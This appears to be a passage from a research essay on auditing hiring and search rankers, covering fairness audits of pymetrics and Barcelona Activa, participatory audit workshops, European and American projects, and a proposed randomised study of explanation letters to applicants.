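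Four researchers with doctorates in computer science or engineering tried the tool and liked it. They said how easy they found it to use and how confident they felt. The evaluation didn't measure whether they drew correct conclusions, which matters because the tool's explanations can conflict. In another scenario, its two explanation methods gave different results for how much the student-staff ratio affected universities' ranks, and a user could feel confident about either one.

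Data scientists can measure a ranker precisely and still miss what matters to the people in it. Patro and colleagues reviewed research on fair ranking, most of which tries to share out high positions fairly within a single list. They argue that a fair list may do little for the people on it, for several reasons:

- A high position is worth nothing to a candidate whom the software shows after somebody else has filled the vacancy.
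- Early attention can bring in work and good reviews, which then raise a person's later ranks.
- People adapt to the rules. If a fairness rule guarantees every listing some attention, a seller can gain by posting the same listing twice.
- Software often has less information about newcomers, so its estimates of them are less reliable.

An average across jobs can also hide disparities in particular jobs. In the pymetrics hiring data, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the usual warning level of 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, they found that 10.6% of the jobs with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those jobs.

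Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found a similar pattern at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Its staff search for candidates with software from TalentClue and send employers a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. But for full-time jobs the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs the rates were almost equal.

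Researchers can't explain this gap from the records. The records contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so we can't tell whether the men were better qualified for those jobs. TalentClue keeps its matching method secret even from the agency. Its software lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records whether they do, or which search terms they choose. A researcher who watched the staff at work for a few weeks could learn some of this.

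The records also contain nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older people may not register, the staff's searches may exclude them, or somebody may have removed them from the dataset. Researchers can't determine which explanation is right by running statistical tests on the remaining records, but they might find out by talking to a few people at the agency.

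### Can ordinary people audit a ranker?

In a *participatory audit*, the people affected by a system judge it by their own standards instead of leaving the job to experts. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues held three participatory audit workshops in late 2025 with 21 people recruited around a university campus. The participants examined search results from Wikipedia, so they were users of a ranking rather than people it ranked.

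They first searched for "famous doctor" with a simple keyword ranker, which gave poor results, and then with an AI ranker, which gave much better ones. The AI ranker got a perfect score on a standard measure of relevance. Participants noticed that most of the doctors were men and many were European, which the measure does not account for.

The participants were worse at noticing manipulation. The researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography that normally ranked 17th in searches for "Tylenol", a painkiller. This pushed the biography into the top five. Participants generally accepted the results until the organisers prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think the AI ranker's earlier success had made people less critical.

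Job applicants might be more alert because they have something to lose. But they usually see only their own application, and nobody could spot a misplaced biography without seeing the rest of the list. So a participatory audit of a hiring ranker would have to show applicants example lists, perhaps of invented candidates. It would also have to start with the ranker's mistakes, before people had learned to trust it.

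Participants wanted to correct or report bad results as well as understand them. They could filter the results in one task, but one participant compared this to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Rejected applicants could reasonably make the same complaint about an explanation that arrives after the employer has filled the job.

### Projects that have joined the disciplines

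The closest recent example in hiring is FINDHR, a European project on discrimination by recruitment software. The EU's official page on the project, CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*, describes its approach as technical, legal and ethical. Universities, companies and civil society groups took part, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”*. They developed algorithms, methods and training courses.

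The University of Amsterdam's *Tackling discrimination in AI hiring tools* (2026) lists free materials for recruiters, software developers, policymakers, product managers, and auditors. It also lists materials for job seekers, whom such projects can easily overlook. Researchers could give a guide to some applicants and not others to test whether it helps them get jobs.

Dasgupta and Stoyanovich work on two related American projects with grants totalling about $2.8 million, according to NJIT, the New Jersey university where Dasgupta works. One, Trapeze, brings in organisational psychologists to help design hiring tools that recruiters can interpret. The other is for data scientists who build and check rankers.

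Dasgupta explains that responsible AI here means "having agency and control" over how a model is designed, so that data scientists or decision-makers can trust it. The position paper raised concerns about rankees' lack of agency, whereas these projects mainly give more agency to the people who rank them. Applicants may still benefit, since a recruiter who understands a ranking is more likely to notice a mistake in it, but they would depend on the recruiter to look.

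### A joint study of one hiring ranker

A study could follow the same applicants throughout to connect what they believe, what the ranker does and what happens to them afterwards. Suppose a large employer agrees to take part. It fills many similar vacancies, each with 100 applicants and 10 interviews.

Social scientists interview about 40 applicants, including some whom the ranker placed near the bottom. They ask what the applicants think happened to their applications and what they plan to do next. They also watch recruiters use the ranked lists.

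In an **audit with matched applications**, data scientists take real applications, with permission, change one fact at a time, and run each version through a separate copy of the ranker. They record whether the change moves the applicant across the cutoff. Unlike an experiment with fake applications, this doesn't deceive recruiters or take an interview from a real person.

The interviews tell the data scientists which facts to test. If many applicants worry about a gap in their CV, for example, the audit can check whether the gap matters, and the right response depends on both findings:

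| | The ranker penalises a gap | The ranker ignores a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants think it matters | Change the ranker, or let people explain the gap | Tell applicants that it doesn't matter |
| Applicants think it doesn't matter | Warn applicants, and change the ranker or let them explain | Nothing to fix |

Researchers could run a randomised trial of explanations with an employer that treats its first ranking as provisional. Randomly chosen applicants would get a letter with their recorded data, their score and the cutoff, and all applicants would have two weeks to correct or add to their application. Human-computer interaction researchers would design the letter and test whether people understand it.

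The obvious design, sending the letter to a random half of the applicants for each vacancy, could give a badly misleading result. Suppose the 50 people with letters get 6 of the 10 interviews and the 50 without get 4. The letter seems to raise a person's chance of an interview from 8% to 12%, but much of that gain came from overtaking applicants without letters. If all 100 applicants got the letter, there would still be only 10 interviews, so their average chance would be 10%, the same as if nobody got it.

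A better design randomises whole vacancies, so that either all the applicants for a job get the letter or none do. The letter can't change applicants' average chance of an interview, but researchers can compare how many errors applicants correct, how much time they spend, and whether the people interviewed are better qualified.

Such a trial has to be fairly large. If 5% of applicants normally ask for a correction and the researchers want to detect a rise to 8%, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is

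n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and the constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The formula gives about 1,055 people in each group. A trial that randomises vacancies needs more, because applicants for the same vacancy tend to resemble one another. With 100 applicants per vacancy and a correlation of 0.01 between them, it needs about twice as many (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99), or 2,100 people across 21 vacancies in each group. By comparison, the user test of ShaRP's explanations had 13 participants.

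After six and twelve months, the researchers ask all the applicants, including those the employer rejected, whether they have found work and what it pays. The employer can supply performance records, but only for the people it hired. To learn about applicants the ranker passed over, it could add an eleventh interview for each vacancy and offer it to someone drawn at random from the 90 below the cutoff. Over 42 vacancies, that would add 42 interviews. If many of these applicants did well, the employer would have evidence that the ranker was missing good candidates.

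A year is too short to show what happens once everyone has adapted to the letters. Mariani and Lü (2020), in *Network-based ranking in social systems*, suggest studying such feedback with agent-based models, in which simulated people follow set rules. Patro and colleagues also favour simulation but warn that it depends on assumptions about how people behave. The researchers could base the simulated people's rules on what real applicants did in the trial.

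### Measuring the four parts of agency

The study would also need a way to tell whether applicants had gained any agency. Each of the four abilities needs its own measure.

| Ability | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Know | Share of applicants who can say whether a given change would have got them an interview, compared with guessing | People may understand a change that they can't make |
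| Change | Share of people who get an interview after making a change the employer recommended, and the hours it took them | It leaves out the people they displace |
| Contest | Share of serious errors that the employer corrects before it fills the interviews | Researchers may miss some errors too |
| Go elsewhere | Share of applicants recommended by at least one ranker for a job they could realistically take | A recommendation may not lead to an interview |

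To measure knowledge, the researchers check people's answers against the ranker. For example, they might ask C whether a test mark of 87 would have been enough, then enter 87 into the ranker to check. This is a stricter test than asking whether C found the letter clear, since people can find a letter clear and still misunderstand it.

When researchers measure whether people can change their results, they should also report how many people could have made any useful change. If a score depends almost entirely on the past, as TIGER's does, few people can improve it, and a high success rate among those few would be misleading.

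Complaints are a poor guide to whether people can contest a ranking, because most people affected by an error may never discover it. Suppose researchers review a sample of records with applicants after a hiring round and find 200 errors that could have changed who got an interview. Only 40 of the applicants had noticed an error and complained. The employer corrected 30 of those errors, 12 of them in time to help. It could truthfully report that it upheld 75% of complaints, even though it corrected only 6% of the errors in time.

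Researchers could measure whether people can go elsewhere by running each application through the rankers that other employers use. Pymetrics did this for Bommasani and colleagues with its own models. A fuller test would need several vendors to cooperate, and they may be reluctant to let anyone compare their products.

Averaging the four measures into one score would hide important differences between them. Alexander would score well on knowing his rating but close to zero on changing it, so a middling average would make his position look better than it was.

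### Access, consent and influence

Getting access to a commercial ranker is probably the hardest part of this research. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that did not let the company edit, restrict or veto the research. The researchers had to keep some company information confidential, and their access ended in December 2025. They worry that their critical findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory. The EU already requires online platforms with at least 45 million EU users to share data with researchers. A similar law for hiring vendors would need a much lower threshold, because a vendor can affect many careers with far fewer users.

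Even with full access, researchers may find that important data does not exist. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no recorded race, and 24% of the Barcelona records had no gender. Applicants may reasonably fear that an employer will use such details against them. An independent research team could collect the details and keep them from the employer, though some people would still refuse to provide them. Barcelona Activa also keeps no record of the candidates TalentClue's search leaves out, so researchers would have to arrange for the software to store the full list before the study began.

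Consent is difficult because applicants may not feel free to refuse an employer who is about to judge them. The researchers could invite applicants to research interviews only after the employer has made its decision, and never tell the employer who took part. The trial also needs a comparison group that doesn't get the new letter. Where applicants have a legal right to an explanation, that group must still receive whatever the law requires, so the trial could only test whether the new letter improves on the required explanation.

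Finally, people may take part and see nothing change. Rezk and colleagues cite research finding that organisations involve the people affected by AI mainly for commercial reasons. An employer could hold workshops, publish photographs of them and keep the same ranker. To prevent this, researchers could have the employer agree in writing, before the study starts, to act on certain results. For example, it might promise to stop rejecting people automatically if more than 2% of the records checked contain an error that changes who gets an interview. Applicants should help to choose that figure, since they lose interviews when the records are wrong.
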